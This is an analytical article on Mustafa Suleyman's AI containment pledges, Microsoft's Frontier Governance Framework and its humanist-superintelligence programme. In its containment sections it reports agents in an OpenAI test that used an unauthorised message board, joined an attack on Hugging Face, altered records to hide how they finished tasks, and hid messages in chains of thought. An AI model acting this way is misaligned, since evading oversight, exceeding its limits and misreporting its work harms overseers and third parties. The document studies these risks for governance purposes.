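# Mustafa Suleyman's Containment Pledges and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

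## Microsoft's AI leaders, models and safety documents

Mustafa Suleyman is chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own AI models. He says that nobody should build AI that people cannot contain, that sets its own goals or that improves itself. Since November 2025 he has led a programme for what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays subordinate to people. In its public Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft commits to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and to stopping work on a model if it finds a risk it cannot reduce. The pledges come from one executive and the framework from the whole company, so how far the framework holds Microsoft to the pledges depends first on who in the company has the authority to make which commitments.

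### Suleyman and Nadella

Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google bought it in 2014. He later founded a startup, Inflection AI. In March 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, told employees that Suleyman was joining the company to run its AI assistant, Copilot (*Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, 2024). Several Inflection researchers moved with him. By November 2025 the products he helped to shape also included the Edge browser, the Bing search engine and Microsoft's advertising business, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025).

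That remit shrank in 2026. On 17 March, Nadella and Suleyman published their memos to staff in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Nadella put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, in charge of the Copilot experience for consumers and businesses, reporting directly to him. Suleyman remained executive vice president and chief executive of Microsoft AI, also reporting to Nadella, and wrote that he would put "all my energy" into superintelligence and building models for Microsoft over the next five years. GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec* described this as a narrowing of his role. Suleyman presented it as a plan he had been working on for some time. He still has a role in the products, since Andreou has a "dotted line" to him and he sits on the leadership team that coordinates Copilot. He was still in the post in November 2026, when Landymore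 (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, and Abhijith (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, gave him his usual title.

Suleyman is now responsible for the models that Microsoft trains, and much less for the products through which most customers use AI. The distinction matters because Copilot depends heavily on models from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push* pointed out. His pledges concern what people build, and he still runs Microsoft's model development.

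Nadella is responsible for the whole company, including the division of labour he redrew in March. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) mentions neither his office nor Suleyman's in its rule on releasing a risky model. It gives the final decision to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program" or their delegates, without naming them, so readers cannot tell whether Suleyman, who makes the containment pledges, has any part in that decision.

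### The agreement with OpenAI

Until late 2025, a commercial agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited Microsoft's ambitions in AI. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and had exclusive rights to its models, which it sold through its cloud business. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the agreement barred Microsoft from doing its own research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

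It also capped the size of any model that Microsoft could train by setting a ceiling in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn. He could still pursue smaller work, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* mentions small language models and algorithms for images and voice. In August 2025 his division introduced a larger language model, MAI-1-preview, which it trained on 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. Goldman and Kahn gave no figure for the ceiling, so it is hard to know how close that model came to it.

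Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) said on 28 October that it "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". A much looser compute limit remains, but it applies only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI, and only until OpenAI declares that AGI has arrived, a declaration that an independent expert panel must now verify. Microsoft described the compute thresholds as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of that time. Under the agreement, Microsoft also has a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI's new for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

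The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, and no later revision has come to light. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but Microsoft (2026) announced that the licence is no longer exclusive and that OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of how OpenAI's technology progresses. Previously, the payments were to end once the panel had verified AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concluded that the AGI clause was gone entirely. This is correct for the payments, but Microsoft's announcement does not mention the compute thresholds, so an outsider cannot know whether they lapsed or still apply.

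The thresholds may not matter much. In Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* (June 2026), Suleyman says he refuses to let the company "distill" from existing models, meaning train its own on the outputs of a stronger one. If his division works without OpenAI's technology, the thresholds would not apply to its models. That is an inference from one interview, and intellectual property covers more than a model's outputs. But since October 2025, the main limits on what Microsoft trains seem to have been the law and the company's own rules.

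### The MAI Superintelligence Team

Suleyman used the new freedom within nine days, announcing the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025 with himself at its head. (MAI stands for Microsoft AI and is also the prefix of the division's models.) Karén Simonyan, who came from Inflection in the same 2024 deal, became the team's chief scientist, and the first members included researchers hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Superintelligence usually means AI that would outdo all of humanity combined. Goldman and Kahn wrote that the word was, for now, "better marketing than science". They described Microsoft's announcement as one of several like it, the most conspicuous being Meta's rebranding of its AI laboratory a few months earlier.

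Suleyman added the word "humanist" to "superintelligence" and made his case for it in a blog post on the day of the launch. In interviews, he said that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep people in control. He also told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models, meaning models that match the best in the world.

By Suleyman's own account, it went faster. In June 2026, before Microsoft released new in-house models at its developer conference, he told Semafor that the division was "neck and neck" with what had been the state of the art a few months earlier. By September, the website that carries Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* listed a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, a coding model, and others for images, voice and transcription. Microsoft advertises MAI-Thinking-1 there as having "competitive reasoning" at a "mid-weight price",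 a more modest description than Suleyman's. His pledges and the company's framework both have to apply to these models.

### The 2024 commitments and the framework

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for handling the dangers of its most capable models. The company names the abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and explains how it will test for them. It also states at what point the danger becomes too great and what it will do then. Such plans were rare until governments asked for them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Microsoft among them, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, which Suleyman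 had left two months earlier.

The commitments were voluntary but fairly specific. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would judge a risk "intolerable" unless it mitigated it. The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish the details.

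Microsoft met the deadline by publishing the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, which it said "has its genesis" in the Seoul commitments. That version tracked three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, which covers expert-level work without human help, including AI research. The 2026 version added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks, then looks more closely at any that stand out.

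When Microsoft wrote the 2025 version of the framework, its contract with OpenAI still barred it from pursuing AGI and capped the size of its models. The 2026 version, written three months after Suleyman founded his team, is the first since those restrictions ended. Yet its change log attributes the revision to regulation, namely the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and new laws in California and New York. The log does not mention superintelligence or the OpenAI deal, so it does not link the framework to Suleyman's programme.

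### What an essay, a framework and a code can bind

Suleyman has expressed his views mainly in essays and interviews, which are not formally binding. His staff can learn from them what he wants, and journalists can quote them back at him, but no auditor checks them, and Nadella can change his job, as he did in March 2026. When Suleyman says that nobody should build a certain kind of AI, he is also addressing rivals, who don't have to listen to him. His statements can also be only loosely connected to company policy. In an interview with Herrera (2026) for *Microsoft AI chief*, he called on the leading laboratories to coordinate by disclosing their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, but declined to say whether Microsoft was part of any coming safety pact.

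The framework binds Microsoft as a company, through its own procedures. Staff must document their assessments of a model and make a case for releasing it, the Executive Officers decide, and the process is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Employees can report concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation. Microsoft wrote these rules and can change them; it says that it expects to revise the framework significantly over time, and it promises only to publish material changes within 30 days. Outside pressure now comes from the law, since the 2026 version takes its scope from the EU AI Act and the Californian and New York statutes, and Microsoft undertakes to report to regulators what they require. Microsoft describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development". It also covers models from others when Microsoft fine-tunes them substantially, using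 more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model inside Copilot would therefore seem to fall outside the framework in most cases, unless one of those laws puts the model in scope.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct addressed to its models, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Suleyman called it a "constitution of sorts" in a Reuters interview that The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* drew on. Its rules, such as never resisting correction or shutdown, take effect only through training, and only as far as the training works. Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and intends to start training on it afterwards. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company means the code to guide development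 in 2027 and beyond. No current model has been trained on it, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Microsoft is setting up a programme of evaluations, starting with 15 behaviours, to check whether later models comply.

The name is easy to confuse with that of the Microsoft Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which is part of Microsoft's customer contracts and sets out what customers may do with its services. That code places no duties on models or the people who train them.

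### The documents in order

- 21 May 2024: the British and South Korean governments publish the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with Microsoft among the sixteen signatories.
- February 2025: first version of Microsoft's framework, with three tracked capabilities.
- 28 October 2025: Microsoft and OpenAI announce the agreement that frees Microsoft to pursue AGI.
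- 6 November 2025: Suleyman's blog post on humanist superintelligence, along with interviews in Fortune, Axios and Semafor.
- February 2026: second version of Microsoft's framework, with five tracked capabilities.
- 17 March 2026: memos by Nadella and Suleyman on the new division of roles.
- 27 April 2026: Microsoft and OpenAI amend their agreement again.
- 14 September 2026: draft of the Microsoft AI Code of Conduct. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version before the end of the year, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

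## Containment and the AI that Suleyman says should never be built

Suleyman's use of the word "containment" has shifted since 2023. In his book, governments, companies and the public contain a whole technology. In his statements about AI since late 2025, a developer usually contains a single system by enforcing limits on what it can do and how freely it can act, whatever its aims. When he says that nobody should build AI that people cannot contain, he means that a developer should not build a system if it expects those limits to fail. He sometimes moves between these meanings within a single interview, although a company can keep tight limits on its own model and still have no power to stop a rival from building the same thing without them.

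### Containing a technology

In *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as the "ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Their main worry is that as an invention spreads, people will use it in ways its makers never planned. In a passage that his publisher reprinted as *FROM THE PAGE* (Suleyman, 2025), Suleyman gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph to preserve people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people just wanted music. Containment applies at every stage of development and deployment, and sometimes means preventing a technology from spreading in the first place.

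Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that containment is possible, because almost every foundational technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. Their opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", though a later one is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". They think moratoriums are unlikely because they can't see what would persuade states or corporations to give up such powerful tools unilaterally. They also consider bans risky, since societies that stop developing technology tend to become unstable and collapse. So in 2023 Suleyman found it hard to imagine a company stopping on its own, but two years later he promised, with conditions, that Microsoft would.

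The book ends with ten steps towards containment, which begin with engineers and widen to the whole of society:

1. Technical safety: much more safety research, and a fail-safe off switch.
2. Audits of AI systems, to check that the safety measures work.
3. Choke points, such as advanced chip manufacturing, which governments can use to buy time.
4. Makers who accept the burden of proving that their products are safe.
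5. Businesses whose structure balances profit against safety.
6. Governments that license advanced AI, build expertise and tax automation.
7. International alliances and treaties.
8. A culture in which developers share their failures quickly.
9. Public movements that put pressure on everyone else.
10. Coherence, so that the other nine work together.

In their review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs describe the list as at least an inventory of every tool Suleyman can imagine. He campaigned publicly for some of it, arguing in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that governments should license powerful AI systems. Most of the steps concern institutions, and only the first two have much to do with engineering a particular model.

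Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, also warned readers not to picture containment as a magic box that seals a technology away. He wrote that such drastic measures might suit rogue malware or pathogens, but that he generally meant guardrails. He offered questions for judging how hard a technology would be to contain, including whether it has a single purpose or many and whether it can teach itself or run without oversight. He wanted people to favour narrower technologies, and he argued that the more human intervention a technology requires by design, the smaller the chance of losing control of it. His later objections to self-improving and autonomous AI start from these questions, though in 2023 he used them to estimate difficulty and did not base a prohibition on them.

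### Containing one system

By November 2025 Suleyman was applying the word "containment" to individual AI systems. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), the essay that launched his programme, explains "contain" as securing and controlling a system, and "align" as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account. If the bank's software blocks payments over $100, that is containment. If the agent could make a fraudulent payment but doesn't, because its training has given it aims that rule out fraud, that is alignment. The bank's limit works even on an agent with bad aims, as long as the limit holds. By these definitions, the draft Code of Conduct's rule against resisting shutdown is a form of alignment, because it works through training.

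Suleyman described the limits more concretely in an interview that the Italian site TecnoAndroid summarised after Microsoft published the draft in September 2026. In the site's summary, containment means reducing a system's autonomy, deciding which tools it can use, and preventing it from operating outside the environment its developers intended. This is fairly close to the sealed box he played down in 2023.

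### The January 2026 argument

On 7 January 2026 Suleyman argued on X that the industry had its priorities in the wrong order. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) quoted parts of the post and summarised the rest. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Containment and alignment are different things, and a developer can have one without the other.
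2. To steer a system, people must first be able to control it.
3. Without enforceable limits, a system's good behaviour depends on its own cooperation, so that alignment is little more than "asking nicely".
4. Containment therefore has to come before alignment.

The first step is correct by definition, but different things can still depend on each other, and most of the dispute is about whether these two do.

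The second step can be read in two ways, depending on what "control" means. If it means the ability to train, test and correct a system, the premise is plausible, because developers align a model by doing these things and can't do them to a system that has escaped. *The control problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is followed by a discussion in which its author similarly argues that aligning a system's effects on the outside world requires feedback loops of control. The author also argues that not even a superintelligent system could do everything such steering would take, and so is much more pessimistic about the whole project. But "control" could also mean the power to restrain a finished system while it works. The premise is then doubtful, since a patient under anaesthetic can't stop the surgeon and relies on the surgeon's training and aims instead.

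"Asking nicely" describes a written instruction to a model better than it describes training, which changes what the model tends to do. If training had made a model reliably safe, nobody would need to ask it anything. Suleyman has a stronger case when he says that nobody can yet tell whether training has done this. In his November essay he wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met could give a reassuring answer on how to guarantee the safety of a self-improving superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a similar view in an interview with Reed (2026). He thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. If they are right, relying on alignment alone is risky, and enforced limits are a sensible precaution.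 That is a good reason to have both, but it doesn't settle which should come first.

The conclusion also faces a serious objection. People design and operate every limit on an AI system, including closed networks, lists of permitted tools and reviewers who approve actions. A system far better than those people at finding flaws will find some they missed if its aims give it a reason to look. So the more capable the system, the more its containment depends on its alignment, and a developer who puts off alignment until containment is secure may end up with neither. Cutting the system off completely would help but would make it useless, since people want its answers and will act on them.

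Events in 2026 give this some support. Suleyman points to a security test at OpenAI in which, according to TecnoAndroid, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents tried to alter their own records to hide how they had completed tasks. Suleyman uses the case to argue for containment, but these agents got around limits while well short of the superintelligence he worries about. Better engineering might have stopped them, so the case doesn't prove that containment must fail against stronger systems, but it makes it harder to assume that a developer can get containment right first and turn to alignment later.

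Suleyman's essay offers a reply to this objection. He accepts that a system which keeps improving would need containing and aligning "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody knows how to do this. He therefore advises great caution about building such systems at all, and favours building narrower ones in the meantime, which he thinks pose milder containment and alignment problems. On this reading, "containment first" is advice for systems that people can still contain, while the objection concerns systems that he doesn't want anyone to build yet. Limits are also easier to verify than aims, because outsiders can check which tools a system can reach before it runs, but can only infer its aims from its behaviour. The reply is reasonable, but it works only if developers can recognise in advance when a system is about to outgrow its limits.

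He has also argued against a strict order himself. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reported that in September 2026 he told CNBC that an AI which thinks it has rights would be much harder to turn off, interrupt or control. He was criticising Anthropic for training its model Claude on a text that leaves the model's moral status open. According to TecnoAndroid, he added that this was a hypothesis for experiments to test. If it is true, how developers train a model to think of itself partly determines whether they can contain it.

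### What Suleyman has said, in order

The statements below run from 2023 to the end of 2026, and their wording differs more than the headlines suggest.

- 6 September 2023: in the extract from his book, Suleyman forbids nothing. He wants people to favour narrow systems and treats scope for "self-learning or operation without oversight" as a warning sign.
- 6 November 2025: in the essay, he writes that Microsoft is "not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits", and calls for "real restrictions on autonomy". He tells Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".
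- December 2025: in a long interview with Bloomberg (2025), he says that "until we can prove that it will remain safe", Microsoft won't "continue to develop a system that has the potential to run away from us". He calls containment and alignment "red lines".
- 29 December 2025: on BBC radio he urges people to declare their belief in a superintelligence "always aligned to human interest", according to The National (2025).
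- By January 2026: on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast, he describes a superintelligence that can improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently of human control. NDTV Profit reports that he called this scenario "the anti-goal".
- September 2026: "We should not create something that we can't control," he tells CNBC, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*. He says that Microsoft is not trying to create a "silicon species" that sets its own goals and has its own autonomy.
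- 1 December 2026: The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports his latest formulation, from an interview with Axios: "if we can't align it we should not build it".

In the December 2025 interview, Suleyman discusses self-improvement, self-set goals and independent action together, and predicts that such abilities will begin to emerge within five or perhaps ten years. He doesn't call for a ban on them there. He says they raise risk and that developers should approach them with caution, more audits, more transparency and more government involvement. He also wants companies to declare publicly how close they are to each of the three. The podcast remark is harsher, but it concerns a system that has all three abilities and has also escaped human control. The short version of his position, that nobody should build AI that sets its own goals or improves itself,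 is therefore firmer than most of what he has said on the record.

### Absolute and conditional wording

The December 2025 pledge is the most specific of these statements, and the only one that sets out what Microsoft will stop doing and when it may start again. It covers any system with the *potential* to run away, so Microsoft would not have to wait for an incident, and it puts the burden of proving safety on the developer. But the pledge lapses once Microsoft has that proof, and the phrase "continue to develop" leaves room for Microsoft to start developing such a system. Suleyman doesn't say what would count as proof or who would judge it. He had asked who makes that assessment in his essay a month earlier, but didn't answer.

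Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), a news report on the interview dated 11 December, quoted the pledge from "We won't continue" onwards and left out the opening clause, which contained its condition. The omission made a temporary halt sound permanent. Later in the interview, Suleyman agreed to a softer version. Asked whether he would hold back a superintelligence tool from release until he was confident that people could control it, he replied "Yeah, I think that's right". This version is softer because confidence is a lower bar than proof, and because a developer can finish building a system long before deciding whether to release it.

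If nobody has a reassuring answer on safety, as Suleyman wrote, then the pledge, read literally, bars Microsoft for now from continuing work on any system that might run away. But it required little of the company when he made it. He told Bloomberg that he saw no sign of AI systems improving themselves or operating autonomously, and he estimated to Axios that his team's first frontier models were still a year or two away. By September 2026 he sounded more concerned. He told CNBC about a new OpenAI report that agents had tampered with their chains of thought, the working notes a model writes as it reasons, to leave messages for future versions of themselves. He called it "a pretty serious situation".

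The CNBC statement has no exceptions and no time limit. It shifts from what Microsoft *won't* do to what people *should not* do, so Microsoft could fall short of it without breaking a promise. Its wording also implies that people either have control or lack it, but in practice they may be able to stop a model today and be less sure about stopping its next version.

The wording from December 2026 replaces containment with alignment as the test. If Suleyman meant it strictly, an aligned system would pass even if nobody could contain it, and good containment would not be enough for a system with doubtful aims. In January he had dismissed alignment without containment as asking nicely, so he probably still wants both, as he did when he called them red lines. The News International paraphrases him as saying that companies should stop developing models they cannot reliably control, which also doesn't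 separate the two. He may have been speaking loosely, but a developer who wanted to comply would still need to know which test to apply. Microsoft's framework has its own pause clause, which doesn't use his wording.

### Three hard cases

An AI agent might write the code for training its successor while engineers review every change before running it. This is close to what Suleyman described to Bloomberg when he said that systems "could improve their own code". By his 2023 questions, though, the design requires human intervention, which lowers the risk of losing control. None of his statements forbids the arrangement. Under the position he took in the December 2025 interview, it would require caution, audits and a public declaration of how near the company is to self-improvement. Much then depends on how closely the engineers review the code. An engineer who understands each change and rejects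 some of them is still directing the work. If the agent produces more code than the engineers can follow and they approve nearly all of it, the system is improving its successor with very little human work, even though the formal procedure is the same. Suleyman has given no measure for telling these situations apart, so a company could move from the first to the second without ever having to declare anything.

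A model that works alone for days on a goal someone has given it is harder to classify. It seems to escape the objection to AI that sets its own goals, but a long task requires it to choose intermediate goals, and those can go badly wrong even when the original instruction is harmless. People gave the agents in OpenAI's test their task, which did not include the unauthorised message board. Knowing who chose the original goal therefore does little to separate safe systems from dangerous ones.

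Independent action is the more relevant property here, and Suleyman treats it as a matter of degree. The essay opposes "high degrees of autonomy" but doesn't say how many hours or which actions would be too much. He told Bloomberg that Copilot Actions, an experimental Microsoft agent that clicks and types in a user's browser, was "quite safe" because it always asks permission before its next action. A model that runs for days without asking lacks that safeguard. It could still count as contained in the sense he used in September 2026 if its developers restricted its tools and environment and could stop it at any time. His words seem to allow such a model under those conditions, but they would leave the developers to show that the restrictions hold for the whole run.

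A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. Once a developer publishes them, other people can run the model on their own machines, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot limit its tools or switch it off. This is the clearest failure of containment of the three cases, in the sense used in *The Coming Wave*, because nobody can close the technology down or stop it spreading. According to Summify's *Can We Contain Artificial Intelligence?*, a machine-made summary of a conversation between Suleyman and the podcaster Sam Harris, one of their concerns was the spread of open-source models, since it lowers the barrier to exercising power. Yet in the Bloomberg interview Suleyman spoke warmly of open source, saying that it was "doing very well" and that falling costs meant everybody would get access.

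Suleyman does not mention public weights in any of his pledges. He has no need to for a small model that could not escape human control, and he can consistently welcome such releases. Models near the threshold are more difficult. If Microsoft keeps one on its own servers and later finds that it is more dangerous than expected, the company can still shut it down. Microsoft could not shut down copies that other people had already downloaded, so it would need the proof Suleyman speaks of before making the weights public.

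## Humanist superintelligence and the case for domain-specific AI

Suleyman's November 2025 essay, which launched his programme, describes what Microsoft will build instead of the AI that his pledges rule out. He expects humanist superintelligence to be safer largely because it will tend to be domain-specific, excelling in one field, such as medicine, but not at everything. But his main example runs on a general-purpose model, and the reasoning model that Microsoft introduced in June 2026 is also general-purpose.

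### The argument of the essay

Suleyman thinks a superintelligence would have learned how to learn, so it would probably keep improving. His alternative, humanist superintelligence, starts from specific social problems. He names three areas where he expects it to matter: an AI companion for everyone who wants one, medicine, and cheap clean energy. He also insists that developers put avoiding harm before accelerating.

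His case comes down to four steps:

1. Nobody can yet guarantee that a superintelligence which keeps improving itself will stay safe.
2. Domain-specific systems pose less severe containment and alignment problems.
3. Domain-specific systems would still deliver almost all the benefits of AI.
4. Developers should therefore build domain-specific systems, at least until someone can give the missing guarantee.

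Suleyman's claim varies in strength. Early in the essay he writes that his approach will unlock "almost all the benefits" of AI and avoid the most extreme risks. Later he promises all the goodness of science without the uncontrollable risks, and near the end he hopes only to avoid "some of the risks". The last version is the easiest to defend, but it implies only that domain-specific AI is better than the alternative, not that it is safe.

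The name is also a problem. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, a shorter version published by Project Syndicate the next day, Suleyman (2025) defined superintelligence as the point at which AI exceeds human-level performance at all tasks. In the same article, which Business and Finance republished, he called for "domain-specific superintelligence". Taken literally, this is a contradiction, because a system that beats people at everything isn't specific to one domain. He presumably means AI that is superhuman within one field, as chess programs have been for decades. That reading makes sense and helps his argument, since chess programs have never been hard to contain.

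### Self-improvement and the demand for a guarantee

The essay's claim about the missing guarantee is its best supported. Suleyman himself offers little evidence for it. He says that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer, and he invites readers to send a rebuttal. But anyone who claims to have the answer should produce it, and the OpenAI agents that got around their limits in July 2026 have made that harder to do.

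An opponent could reply that a guarantee is too much to ask, since engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall. Suleyman also holds his own programme to a much lower standard, since it only has to be less risky than the alternative. The double standard is reasonable if the worst accident with a domain-specific system would be far smaller than the worst with a self-improving superintelligence. So his case depends mainly on whether narrow systems are easier to contain.

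On the day of the launch, Suleyman told Axios that gains in performance would come from recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI helps build the next, and that Microsoft was right to be pursuing it too. This is hard to square with the essay, which warns against systems that improve autonomously. He called the decision about when to let systems learn on their own difficult to manage. Perhaps he meant supervised self-improvement, in which people direct each round, but he doesn't draw that distinction in either place or say how much supervision would be enough.

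### When a narrow system is easier to contain

Suleyman gives one sentence to the claim that domain-specific systems are easier to contain, though some reasons for it are easy to see. A model that knows only about X-ray images can't write malicious code or persuade an engineer to unlock something. Testers can also test it in a larger share of the situations it will encounter. And a system has to find flaws in its containment before it can exploit them, so a model without the relevant skills is unlikely to escape, whatever its aims.

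How safe a domain-specific AI is depends on the domain. A system that was superhuman at virology and hopeless at everything else could help someone make a biological weapon. A system that excelled only at AI research might be the self-improving superintelligence that Suleyman warns against, so a developer could follow his advice to specialise and still build what he wants to avoid.

How a developer makes a system narrow also matters. The developer can train a model only on material from its field, so that it never learns dangerous skills from elsewhere, or give a general-purpose model a narrow job and few tools. In the second case the model keeps its other skills, so safety depends on containment. Suleyman's essay doesn't distinguish between the two methods, and its main example uses general-purpose models.

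### MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is software that steers a language model through a medical diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft AI study that Suleyman co-wrote, tested it on 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases for their difficulty and teaching value. For each case, the doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then has to ask questions, order tests and commit to a diagnosis.

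A second language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when someone asks for it. If someone orders a test that the original case doesn't mention, the model invents a plausible result, because an answer of "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong choice. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from one to five. A score of four or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would stay much the same. The researchers estimated the cost of each case from the prices of a large American health system, adding $300 for every visit to a doctor.

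The orchestrator has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another chooses the tests that would best distinguish them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator's panel considered early on that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

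For comparison, the researchers recruited 21 American and British doctors with a median of 12 years' experience, who worked through the 56 most recent cases in a chat window. Nori and colleagues report these averages:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheapest of the strong versions | 79.9% | $2,396 |
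| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO's results are impressive, but Suleyman's essay overstates them. He writes that the system reached 85%, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. The doctors averaged 20%, and the best of them got 41%. He also combines the accuracy of one version of the system with the lower cost of another. The version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors did, and the version that cost about a fifth less than the doctors scored 79.9%.

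The researchers also barred the doctors from using search engines, because the cases are online, and the doctors couldn't refer hard cases to specialists, as generalists can in practice. None of the patients was healthy, so the study can't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that isn't there. These conditions probably widened the gap between the doctors and the AI, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

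None of this makes MAI-DxO domain-specific in the sense the essay's argument requires. Its task is narrow, since it can only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, but the model that does the reasoning is general-purpose. With a short generic prompt, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly. The orchestrator with no budget limit raised that by about three points, which was not statistically significant, though its 40% saving on tests was. The software also works with models from Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and it raised accuracy by 11 points on average. Nori and colleagues attribute AI's large lead over individual doctors to the models' ability to reason across specialties with both a generalist's range and a specialist's depth, which is an advantage of generality.

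MAI-DxO is good evidence that a general-purpose model can do valuable work inside tight limits. A hospital that used it would run much less risk than one that gave the same model a web browser and the power to prescribe. But somebody has to build the general-purpose model first, and the containment problem begins at that stage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them. To support his claim about narrow systems, Suleyman would need a medical model that did as well without ever having had the general skills.

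### The companion and the Build 2026 models

The AI companion fits the argument even less well. Suleyman wants it to help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, adapt to each person's life and sometimes push back in their interest. It would also work alongside teachers and tailor lessons to every student. A product like this needs wide knowledge, a long memory and some freedom to act for its user, so it is general by design. He promises it will support human connection and never replace it, which is a sensible aim but has no bearing on how hard the companion would be to contain. The essay's closest thing to an explanation is the phrase "tend towards the domain specific", which leaves room for exceptions, and the companion would be a very large one.

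At its Build developer conference in June 2026, Microsoft introduced seven models of its own. TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* reported that Suleyman presented them as part of the work towards humanist superintelligence. Several are specialised, including models for images, voice and transcription, and MAI-Code-1, a coding model meant for GitHub. Coding is a narrower task than answering general questions, but AI also needs that skill to work on other AI, so specialising in it does little to ease the worry about self-improvement.

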